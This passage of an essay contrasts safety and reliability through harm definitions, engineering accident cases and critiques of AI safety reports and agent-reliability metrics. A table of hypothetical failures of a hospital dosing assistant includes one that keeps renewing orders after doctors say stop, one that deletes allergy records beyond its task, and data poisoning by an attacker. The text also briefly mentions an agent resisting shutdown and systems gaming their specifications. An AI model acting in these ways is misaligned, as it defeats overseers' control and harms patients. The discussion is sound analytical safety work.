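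Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, set a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves him below this level and causes that outcome rather than a better one. For example, a customer doesn't tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, it is reasonable to set the default at the waiter's income with the tip, so the customer harms him. That default isn't reasonable in much of Europe. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the default, and Beckers and his co-authors consider this flexibility an advantage.

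The *pre-emption problem* is harder. Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the simple account implies that Alice did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues answer with a theory of causation that lets them hold some facts fixed while changing others. In reality, Eve stole nothing. If they hold that fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob still has his clubs, so Alice's theft caused his loss. Richens and colleagues get the same result by excluding the effect of Alice's theft on what Eve did.

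The same problem arises in an example by Beckers and colleagues, in which a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit within 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, its driver. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him much more severely. If the only options were to hit the vehicle or the fence, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says that he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree about which options the car should have had, and the definition doesn't settle that.

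Both approaches have awkward cases. Beckers and colleagues object that, on Richens and colleagues' definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines does no harm when a patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the medicine, if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a basis for comparison, and that giving no treatment is the better default here. In their own counterexample, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. On Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because the comparison may keep fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't shoot. That seems wrong, since the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

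They also disagree about the two drugs. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers and his co-authors, extends their definition to amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues point out that the first drug is harmful under this extended definition, because some patients who die with it would have survived with the second. On the example's assumptions, this applies to 160 of the 200 who die. Whether the first drug "harms nobody" therefore depends on whether one compares it with no treatment or with the best available treatment for each patient.

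Ladkin proposed defining safety by harm, which removes the word "risk", but applying the definition to cases like these requires a default, a measure of wellbeing and a theory of what would have happened otherwise. Leveson's definition avoids much of this, because a death can be a loss whether or not the patient would have died anyway. But we then can't distinguish the two drugs by simply counting losses, since 200 patients die with either one.

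### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians among them

The second drug harms patients at random, and each patient also had a good chance of benefiting. Other technologies put most of the danger on people who get little of the benefit. Koopman and Widen imagine a driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Suppose 1,000 people a year died on the roads before, 200 of them pedestrians. With the system, 500 die, 400 of them pedestrians, and deaths among everyone else fall from 800 to 100.

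The system cuts deaths from 1,000 to 500 a year, which is a strong argument for allowing it. Someone who didn't know whether he would be walking or driving would probably choose it, but people often do know. Someone who can't afford a car faces twice the danger so that others can travel more safely, and nobody asked for her consent. Each year, at least 200 pedestrians die who would have lived without the system. This doesn't prove that the system is unacceptable, but pedestrians have good reason to object to the added danger, which the total doesn't show.

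*Quantifying Harm* reaches a similar conclusion about policies. The simplest way to calculate harm to society is to add up the harm to each person, but a policy judged this way can place most of the harm on one group. For example, a rule that makes certain people go to work during a pandemic may mainly affect one sex or ethnic group. The paper proposes that a model include a list, drawn up in advance, of groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. Drawing up the list in advance also has a statistical advantage, because if analysts divide a population into hundreds of small groups afterwards, deaths will have risen in some of them by chance alone.

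### Safety as a set of constraints

In 2024, after robotaxis had obstructed emergency crews, among other incidents, Koopman and Widen proposed dealing with unequal harm by changing the definition of safety. They call a system's safety acceptable if a safety case shows that the system meets all its *safety constraints*, which they define as limits that "stakeholder requirements" impose on risk or other aspects of the system. They would avoid the word "safe" on its own.

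A limit on total risk would usually be one of the constraints. Others might limit the risk to pedestrians, or require a car to stop at stop signs even if a study found that rolling through them reduced rear-end collisions. Engineers who use STPA derive constraints from hazards, but Koopman and Widen also allow constraints that come from law or ethics. They broaden "loss" to include negative effects on society, and "risk" to include patterns of losses, so that many small losses to the same group can matter more than their sum.

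Defining safety as meeting a set of constraints is a middle position between defining it by risk and defining it by harm. It is close to the standards' definition if the only constraint is a limit on total risk, and close to Leveson's approach if the constraints forbid the states that lead to losses. Its main advantage is that a manufacturer can't make up for breaking one constraint by doing very well on another, such as by saving more passengers when its cars kill too many pedestrians.

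Despite that advantage, a constraint can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a second driving system would reduce total deaths from 1,000 to 600 a year and leave pedestrian deaths at 200. A constraint that pedestrian deaths must not rise would permit the second system and forbid the first, so 100 more people would die each year than with the first. Some people would accept those extra deaths for the sake of fairness, and others would think that indefensible. If the second system took a year longer to develop, waiting for it would lead to another 500 deaths. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce a system's net benefit, and possibly even its net safety.

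A pass/fail test also doesn't show how bad a failure is. A car that breaks a minor traffic rule and a car that kills pedestrians both fail because they violate a constraint. If constraints conflict, as the hospital's did, engineers will probably have to compare risks after all.

Much therefore depends on who sets the constraints. The definition requires identifying the stakeholders whom losses might affect, but Koopman and Widen don't explain how to choose among stakeholders who disagree. If every stakeholder could add a constraint, any one of them could veto a system. If manufacturers choose which requests to accept, they can leave out the inconvenient ones, and pedestrians have little influence over manufacturers because they don't buy the cars as pedestrians. A regulator could instead set the limit on pedestrian deaths after hearing from both pedestrians and passengers. The manufacturer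 would then have to show that its cars met the limit, but would have no say in whether harm to pedestrians counted.

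## How safety and reliability come apart

Engineers have often tried to prevent harm by making equipment fail less often, and with older machinery this worked well. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson gives the example of a pressurised tank. Moisture corrodes the metal until the tank bursts, and the fragments injure workers nearby. If engineers coat the metal or make it thicker, the tank bursts less often and fewer workers get hurt.

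The link between safety and reliability is even closer in aviation, because losing certain functions in flight leads directly to an accident. A driver whose engine dies can usually stop at the roadside, but a pilot who loses several engines has to land within a certain distance, whether or not there is an airport there. A total failure of the flight controls will almost certainly end in a crash. But Ladkin points out that safety doesn't depend on every part of an aircraft. The recognition light under the fuselage matters for safety, while a passenger's reading lamp does not.

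Whether fewer failures mean fewer accidents depends on how often people come to harm with and without a failure. If F stands for a failure, then

P(loss) = P(F) × P(loss given F) + P(no F) × P(loss given no F)

More reliable equipment has a lower P(F). The tank harms workers only when it bursts, so the last term is zero. Halving the number of bursts then halves the number of accidents, as long as each burst is no worse than before. Reliability is a much poorer guide to safety if equipment can harm people without failing, or if most failures are harmless.

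### Why software weakened the link

Leveson writes in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* that the usual methods of safety analysis are 50 to 75 years old and assume that accidents result from failing components. When engineers developed these methods, they could plan for most interactions between parts and test a machine thoroughly before anyone relied on it. They could protect people against a pump failure by installing a second pump.

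Software does not wear out like a pump, and a spare computer running the same program will do the same thing as the first. But the program may meet a requirement that is itself wrong. For example, if an expert on autopilots forgets to tell a programmer something important about how a new autopilot should behave, the programmer can do everything the expert asked for and still produce a dangerous autopilot.

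Leveson describes a case in which Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. In a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Nobody involved in the test knew that the software was designed to substitute a different missile if the chosen one was in a bad position. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the software fired a live missile instead. It did what its designers intended, so by the usual definition nothing had failed.

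In 2011, Leveson wrote that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She cited Robyn Lutz's study of 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could endanger the spacecraft came most often from requirements that did not match what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system. This supports Leveson's view, but Lutz looked only at errors that engineers found during integration and system testing, and they may already have removed many coding errors by then.

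Leveson (2020) wrote in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that she had seen hundreds of accidents involving software, and that none had come from wrongly implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe. The word "complete" makes this claim hard to disprove, since after almost any accident somebody can say that the requirements should have ruled it out.

Leveson concludes that making software more reliable will have little effect on safety. That seems too strong for software whose failure is dangerous, such as a program that controls an airliner in flight. But her evidence shows that removing coding errors will not correct a wrong requirement.

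### Accidents in which the equipment worked

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The aircraft could slow down using wheel brakes, panels on the wings called ground spoilers, and thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards. Using the reversers in the air could cause a crash, so the software kept them locked until a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each main landing gear compressed its shock absorbers. The spoilers had a similar lock.

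The pilots had banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind, so its right wheels touched down first. The left wheels followed nine seconds later, when the aircraft had used more than half of the 2,800-metre runway. Until then, the reversers and spoilers stayed locked, and the pilots could not override this. The wheel brakes took about another four seconds to start working on the wet surface. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, about 130 kilometres per hour, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

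Leveson explains the crash as a mismatch between two process models. The pilots believed they had landed, while the software was using data that indicated they had not. The lock worked as specified, but its designers had not allowed for a landing like this one. More reliable sensors would not have helped, since they would also have shown that the left shock absorber was not compressed. Removing the lock would have brought back the danger of using the reversers in the air. The designers needed a better way to detect that the aircraft was on the ground.

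The equipment worked as specified, but the crew made serious mistakes. They landed too fast, with a tailwind far above the permitted limit, when they could have broken off the landing and tried again. Investigators considered this the main cause of the accident, though the lock also contributed.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a purer case because it had no crew, but the evidence is less certain. The lander probably crashed as in Thomas's example of a landing spacecraft, when its leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded and the software shut down the engines too early. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, such signals were normal, and the software responded as its programmers had been told it should, but nobody had told them to make it ignore the leg sensors above 40 metres. NASA's Mars Program Independent Assessment Team found that engineers had wired the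 sensors incorrectly for a system test, so the test did not show the false signals, and nobody repeated it with the right wiring. The team could not confirm the cause of the crash because the lander sent back no data during its descent.

Someone could object that both systems failed as a whole, since the aircraft did not stop in time and the lander did not land. These accidents show that reliable parts can make up an unreliable system, but not that a reliable system can be dangerous. Leveson's chemical plant is reliable as a whole and still dangerous, because it meets its daily quota while it poisons the neighbourhood.

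A single reliability figure can hide how often a plant releases poison, even if releasing no poison is one of the plant's required functions. A defender of reliability could propose including it, since a plant that reliably performed all its functions would then be safe by definition, at least as far as poison is concerned. But suppose one plant misses its quota on 1 per cent of days and never releases poison, while another always meets its quota but releases poison on 1 per cent of days. Both are 99 per cent reliable. Leveson avoids this confusion by keeping safety constraints separate from a system's mission.

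Leveson also compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert. She concludes that safety, unlike reliability, depends on context. Strictly speaking, reliability also depends on conditions, since sand may jam a gun, but bystanders do not affect whether it fires.

Her claim that most major accidents occur when a system is operating with high reliability is weaker evidence. Engineers have spent decades preventing failures. If they have succeeded, most remaining accidents will have other causes, even if reliable equipment prevents a great deal of harm.

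### Failures that hurt nobody

A passenger lift can break down every week without injuring anyone. A spring presses the brake closed, and an electromagnet holds it open while the lift is moving. If the power fails, the magnet releases the brake and the spring closes it, which stops the lift. People get stuck, but they do not fall. Engineers call such a device *fail-safe* because it fails into a safe state. In the formula, P(F) is high, but P(loss given F) is close to zero.

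Reliability still matters, because the lift is safe only if the spring and the brake pads work when the power fails. Fail-safe design reduces the number of parts that people's lives depend on, and a spring is easier to inspect than a whole lift with its motor and electronics.

It also requires a safe state for the device to fail into. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson explains that this works because sailors can only make a plane that is landing fly another circuit, and there is usually little other traffic around the ship. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Such an airport therefore cannot rely on aborted landings alone for safety, and may have to change its procedures or redistribute its traffic.

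People can also be unreliable and safe. Operators who ignore a prescribed procedure are unreliable by the usual definition, but they have sometimes prevented accidents this way because the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, by contrast, the operators followed their training, which contributed to the accident. Leveson notes that managers tend to praise or punish people for breaking the rules depending on how things turn out.

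### Success and loss in Ladkin's model

In Ladkin's model of three objects, the chances of success and loss follow exactly from a few rules, whereas people can argue about what counts as a failure in real accidents.

The objects *x*, *y* and *z* are each in state 1, 2 or 3. A three-digit number gives their states in order, so 112 means that *x* and *y* are in state 1 and *z* is in state 2. At each step one object moves up to its next state, and all possible moves are equally likely. An object in state 3 can't move. The system consists of *x* and *y*, and *z* is its environment. At the start, *x* and *y* are in state 1, and *z* is equally likely to be in any state.

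The system succeeds if it gets *y* to state 3 while *x* is still in state 1. The only loss is 123, and a run that passes through it does not count as a success, even if *y* reaches state 3 afterwards. If *x* leaves state 1 before either happens, the run can no longer end in success or loss. In effect, *x* is a part that sometimes aborts the run.

The chances are easiest to calculate by working backwards. From 122, each object is equally likely to move next. The run ends with neither success nor loss if *x* moves, succeeds if *y* moves and ends in loss if *z* moves. From 113, *z* can't move, so there is an even chance that *y* moves and causes a loss. These results give the chances for the earlier states.

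| State | Chance of success | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 113 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 121 | 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 |
| 112 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18 |
| 111 | 1/3 × 4/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/27 | 1/3 × 1/9 + 1/3 × 5/18 = 7/54 |

The run starts in 111, 112 or 113 with equal probability, so the overall chances are the averages for those three states:

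success: (5/27 + 1/9 + 0)/3 = 8/81, or about 9.9 per cent

loss: (7/54 + 5/18 + 1/2)/3 = 49/162, or about 30.2 per cent

The remaining 59.9 per cent of runs end in neither. Ladkin concludes that the system is not very reliable and that its chance of loss is quite high. But a small change to his rules shows that reliability and safety need not rise and fall together.

| Version of the model | Success | Loss | Neither |
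|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 9.9% | 30.2% | 59.9% |
| *y* frozen | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| *x* frozen | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| *z* frozen | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| *y* can't leave state 1 while *z* is in state 3 | 9.9% | 6.2% | 84.0% |

If *y* is stuck in its first state, the system is safe but useless, like a car that won't start, because it never causes a loss and never succeeds.

Now suppose an engineer notices that *x* aborts most of the runs and fixes it in place. The success rate rises to two and a half times what it was. The rate of loss rises by about the same factor, because many of the aborted runs would have ended in loss. An engineer who measured only success would see a great improvement and miss the rise in losses.

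Freezing *z*, the environment, makes the system both more reliable and safer. A factory does this when it keeps the temperature around a machine constant. The last version prevents the direct move from 113 to 123. This cuts the chance of loss by four-fifths and has no effect on success, because no run that reaches 113 can succeed.

Under both kinds of definition, safety depends on the loss column. Ladkin gives the single loss a severity of 1, so the risk equals its probability. Someone who accepted a risk of 10 per cent would call the last version safe, while someone who required freedom from loss would accept only the version with *y* frozen. Neither could tell from the success column whether a version was safe. A model this small can't show how often safety and reliability diverge in real systems, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that they always go together.

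Ladkin originally used the model to show that a list of hazards can miss some accidents. Under the definition he used, the direct move from 113 to 123 passes through no hazard, yet it accounts for about 80 per cent (39/49) of the total probability of loss. Ladkin suggests that when a system is one likely move away from a hazard, engineers should try to prevent that move by design. The last version of the model applies the same idea to the move from 113 to 123.

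### Two detectors

Safety and reliability can also conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but the pressure may be higher when it does. If it bursts half as often and does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by half. The most effective protections against detonating a nuclear bomb by accident also make it less likely to go off when somebody wants it to.

The conflict is easy to calculate for an automatic shutdown system. Suppose a chemical reactor has two overheating detectors. Each misses 1 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks when nothing is wrong. Assume that an error by one detector doesn't change the chance of an error by the other.

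If either detector can stop the reactor, the pair misses a danger only when both miss it:

missed dangers: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

needless stops: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or 1.99 per cent

If both detectors must agree before the reactor stops, the pair misses 1.99 per cent of dangers and stops the reactor needlessly in only 0.01 per cent of checks.

Suppose the two detectors check the reactor a million times, and it is overheating in 100 of those checks. If either detector can stop the reactor, they will probably catch every case of overheating but cause about 19,900 needless stops. If both must agree, they will miss about two cases and cause about 100 needless stops. A supplier could call either arrangement "more reliable" than a single detector, because the first is better at stopping an overheating reactor and the second is better at keeping a sound one running.

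The first arrangement is safer if stopping the reactor is harmless. But operators who face thousands of needless stops may switch the detectors off, which leaves them with no protection. A third detector can reduce this conflict. If the reactor stops only when at least two of the three detectors signal danger, the system misses about 0.03 per cent of dangers and stops the reactor needlessly in about 0.03 per cent of checks. Both rates are lower than a single detector's, but three detectors cost more.

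As with safety barriers, these figures depend on the errors being independent, and Leveson warns that this assumption often does not hold in systems that rely heavily on software. Detectors that run the same program with the wrong temperature limit will all miss the same dangers.

Adding safety equipment can also create new dangers. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

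### Reliable organisations

Some sociologists have studied *high reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, to find out how they avoid accidents. One of them, Karlene Roberts, proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that a dangerous activity could go wrong at any second. That gives 86,400 opportunities for failure a day, so an organisation could have a fatal accident every day and still count as highly reliable. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period.

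They also argue that safety was the main goal of most of the organisations in these studies. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, so its crew can put safety first. Most organisations have other goals, and employees may pursue those goals reliably at the expense of safety. Before the Columbia accident of 2003, NASA gave its space shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch for the International Space Station. Managers said safety came first, but the screensaver reminded employees of the deadline.

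The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson stresses that the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made reasonable decisions based on what they knew, without seeing how those decisions combined. The first officer, for instance, went to the wheelhouse before the doors were closed, as was common when the ship had to keep to its schedule.

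The accident did involve unreliability, since the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. But the ship's designers could have protected the passengers against such a lapse without making the crew any more reliable. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, and a light there showing whether they were open would have given him a chance to stop before the ferry reached open water.

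## Does AI research mistake reliability for safety?

Safety and reliability are different properties, but that doesn't show that AI researchers confuse them. Ladkin suspected in 2018 that they do, and his evidence was a list of research topics that he wrote all "obviously affect system reliability".

The list came from a blog post, *Conceptual issues in AI safety*. Victoria Krakovna, the researcher whose website started the mailing-list discussion, had responded to the post on her own blog. Ladkin was criticising the post's author, but the author partly agreed with him. The author wasn't attached to the word "safety" either, preferring to call the short-term topics "machine learning security", and thought that many kinds of safety research could just as well be called "doing machine learning better".

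### The topics on the list

The hospital's dosing assistant can help test Ladkin's claim. For each topic, the table gives an example of what could go wrong.

| Topic | Example | Does the assistant still do its job? | Could it hurt someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker alters training records so that the assistant proposes overdoses of one drug | No | Yes |
| Training set inference | An outsider works out that a politician's medical record was in the training data | Yes | Yes, through loss of privacy |
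| Lack of interpretability | Nobody can tell why the assistant proposed a dose | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Bias | The assistant makes more errors for one ethnic group | Less well for that group | Yes |
| Side effects | Asked to speed up the pharmacy's computer as well, the assistant deletes old allergy records | Yes | Yes |
| Situations unlike training | The assistant learned only from adults, and the patient is a child | Probably not | Yes |
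| Loss of control | The assistant keeps renewing orders after doctors tell it to stop | That depends on what its job is | Yes |

Data poisoning fits Ladkin's claim best, because the assistant proposes wrong doses. Even so, a reliability figure might not reveal the problem. If the drug accounts for one proposal in 10,000, the assistant could get every one of those doses wrong and still be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

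A reliable system can still cause harm. In training set inference, the politician suffers a real loss although every dose is correct. Side effects are also harms of this kind, since a system causes them while carrying out its task. Bias is only sometimes a reliability problem. Unequal error rates are one for the patients who get the errors, but a hiring program that faithfully copies its buyer's past discrimination is doing what the buyer asked. Interpretability is a way of finding out what a system is doing, so it can help with both safety and reliability.

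If an assistant's job is to keep patients supplied with their drugs, it is performing well when it ignores an order to stop. Leveson would treat "Stop when a doctor says so" as a separate safety constraint. Ladkin was right that the list of topics didn't name anyone who might get hurt. But one sentence per topic is enough to identify such a person, and some of these people would be hurt while the system was working.

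### Learning how AI goes wrong

Krakovna's website also linked to a database of AI systems that had met their specifications in undesirable ways. Morgan praised the database before Ladkin had written anything, and later told Ladkin that he was focusing on details and missing the larger problem. Morgan argued that engineers could hardly classify the mistakes that AI makes, so they could not yet devise countermeasures.

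Ladkin answered with the test of acceptable risk from IEC 61508. He added that it is "a wrong approach" to study reliability figures while imagining that one is dealing with safety. Morgan thought engineers might be able to use the test on neural networks trained in advance, but asked how they would assess more novel techniques. AI is useful because it finds solutions that people don't, and for the same reason it may create hazards that nobody suspects, which a hazard analysis can't deal with.

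Ladkin's test requires a list of ways a system could hurt people, and a database of surprises helps engineers write that list. But a hospital can't determine from the database whether a particular network, in a particular place in its dosing system, poses an acceptable risk.

Two days later, Dariusz Walter looked through the database and found that none of the systems had broken the rules they were given. "They definitely seem to be reliable", he wrote. The rules themselves had gaps. As an example, he imagined a machine that uses a thermal sensor to judge whether people are harmed, and so might kill someone and keep the body at the right temperature in a slow cooker. Matthew Squair recalled Leveson's advice to judge safety against what people want, because a specification can always be wrong. Rob Alexander, of the University of York, pointed out that safety researchers at DeepMind, an AI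 company, already distinguished the "ideal" specification (roughly, what people want) from the "revealed" one (roughly, what the system actually pursues).

Krakovna worked on this problem herself. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, the post that led Ladkin's correspondents to the list, explains that an objective is only a stand-in for what its designer wants, so a system can score highly on it without doing what the designer wants. Leveson says much the same about software that correctly implements a flawed requirement. Krakovna, whose website prompted Ladkin's complaint, was therefore collecting examples of a distinction he accused her field of missing.

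### The International AI Safety Report

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, made this criticism of a much more influential text, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and ninety-six experts contributed to it. A week after it appeared, Dobbe (2025) objected in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that it defined safety as "The property of avoiding harmful outputs". A model produces outputs, but whether anybody gets hurt depends on the people, procedures and other machines around the model. The report's definition of a "system" included user interfaces and content filters but no people.

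Dobbe thinks the remedies in the report have the same limitation. Training a model with human feedback or filtering its answers may make its outputs more reliable, but developers can't claim that the model is safe without knowing where people will use it. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already applied Leveson's lesson that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. In 2025 he gave an example of each point. An accurate face recognition system can help a malicious government persecute a minority. A weather model used in aviation can be wrong without endangering anyone, because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

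Dobbe's main quotation is weaker evidence than these examples. The report concluded that no current method can "reliably prevent" even overtly unsafe behaviour, and he takes this as a sign that its contributors were thinking about reliability. But they were asking how reliably a safeguard works, which IEC 61508 also covers for safety functions. A lift inspector who wants a reliable brake isn't confusing safety with reliability. Dobbe's objection to looking only at the model is stronger, because a safeguard inside the model can't protect people from a hazard that arises in the hospital.

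The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has different wording.

| Term | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoiding harmful outputs, such as dangerous information, nefarious use or costly malfunctions | "being unlikely to cause harm", through malicious misuse or malfunctions |
| System | AI models with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters | AI models with other components, such as a chat interface |
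| Hazard | An event or activity that could cause harm, such as death, injury, social disruption or environmental damage | An event or activity that could cause harm, such as death or injury |

The new definition of safety refers to harm instead of outputs, which meets part of Dobbe's objection, but the definition of a system still leaves out the doctor and the nurse. The glossary defines reliability separately, as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions the system was designed for. It also explains STPA, including its attention to human factors. Dobbe was one of the informal reviewers, though that doesn't show he prompted any of these changes.

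"Unlikely to cause harm" also brings the definition closer to risk, but it omits severity. A machine with a one-in-a-million chance of bruising somebody is as unlikely to cause harm as one with the same chance of destroying a city.

Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Read strictly, this definition also omits the accidents that Leveson worries about most, in which people get hurt even though everything works. Suppose a delivery company's AI scheduler sets such tight routes that drivers speed and crash. The company meant no harm, and the scheduler did what the company and the developer intended, so the crashes come from neither misuse nor malfunction. They also fall outside the report's third category, systemic risks, which is about jobs and human autonomy.

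Other texts support the charge more directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to analysing catastrophic risks, recommends thinking in "nines of reliability", where 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. It suggests that researchers can keep adding nines "to approach ideal safety". That is true if the nines count the occasions on which nobody gets hurt, but not if they count correct answers. More correct answers would not help the patient with weak kidneys, who got the specified dose. However, the guide also covers hazards from management and a poor safety culture, which more nines would not remove.

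*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, has "safety" in its title, but its subtitle gives the goal as a "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem". The document's structure is more careful than its subtitle. It has separate sections on defining a system's purpose and on checking that the system works as specified, and its chapter on risk assessment covers system safety and loss of control under separate headings.

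### Doing what people intended

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, makes a different charge in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which she wrote in 2023. She thinks AI researchers confuse safety with *alignment*, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Engineers already have a term for a statement of what people want a system to do: a *system requirement*. A *safety requirement* comes from asking how the system could hurt somebody, including while it does what people want. Khlaaf gives an example of each for a self-driving car:

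- System requirement: the car must get into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn.
- Safety requirement: the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and needs to move in front of a motorcyclist travelling at 20. If she takes a second to react, she gets 5 metres closer. Braking at the permitted rate, she gets another 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 metres closer before she has slowed to the car's speed. The car must therefore wait unless the gap is more than about 11 metres, even if it misses its turn. If the car never left its lane, it would satisfy the safety requirement but not the system requirement, which it could satisfy perfectly while ignoring her.

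Khlaaf concludes that developers who treat alignment as safety can neglect safety altogether, because they assume that a system that meets its intent is safe. An alignment researcher could reply that human values include not running over motorcyclists, so a car that truly shared them would not need the second requirement. Khlaaf answers that even well-intentioned specifications leave hazards unexplored, so engineers still have to look for them. The researcher's reply also depends on whose values the system shares. Bengio and colleagues note that "alignment" may refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If the user is a burglar, a system perfectly aligned with that user's intentions is dangerous to other people.

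But Khlaaf goes too far when she says that alignment should not count as part of safety. She defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or harmful way. If an AI agent might resist being switched off, making it less inclined to resist removes one way it could cause harm, though a hospital using it would still need to look for others.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, much as Ladkin would. Shortly afterwards, it describes the aim of AI safety as making systems operate "reliably and beneficially in accordance with human intent and values", which adds reliability and alignment as if they were the same as avoiding harm.

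### Safety as one part of reliability

Some researchers deliberately treat safety as part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Developers usually report how often an agent succeeds, but this rate doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails at the same few tasks from one that fails at random, or a formatting error from a deleted file. The paper therefore divides reliability into four dimensions, including safety, with twelve metrics.

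| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will succeed? | Match between confidence and success rate, ability to tell successes from failures, a score combining both |
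| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

Outcome consistency is meant to measure an agent's reliability separately from its ability. An agent that succeeds at a task with probability *p* scores (2*p* − 1)². One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so an assistant that got the same dose wrong every day would be rated perfectly consistent.

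The safety score is a calculation of risk:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 customer service tasks for an airline. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions and made tools fail on purpose.

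Over the 24 months, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Larger models generally did better on safety but were often no more consistent than smaller ones, so safety and consistency did not improve together even within this scheme.

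In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reported that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities, so developers could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The 2026 metrics partly separate the two, since several of them did not rise much as models became more accurate. But more capable models did follow rules better. That is still good for customers, although the improvement may not continue when agents get harder tasks and more access.

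Rabanser and colleagues group safety with reliability because aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries consider how bad failures are as well as how often they happen. They use "safety" to mean only limits on the severity of an agent's mistakes, leaving out attacks and alignment. They exclude the safety score from the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions. If safety were a fourth, equally weighted dimension, an agent that caused a catastrophe in one task out of 100 would see its overall score fall by only 0.0025.

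The safety score has a milder version of the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1 per cent. The researchers also report violations by severity, which distinguishes the two agents. But the score weights the most severe violations only four times as heavily as the mildest, whereas the hospital counted a death as equal to 10,000 extra days in a ward.

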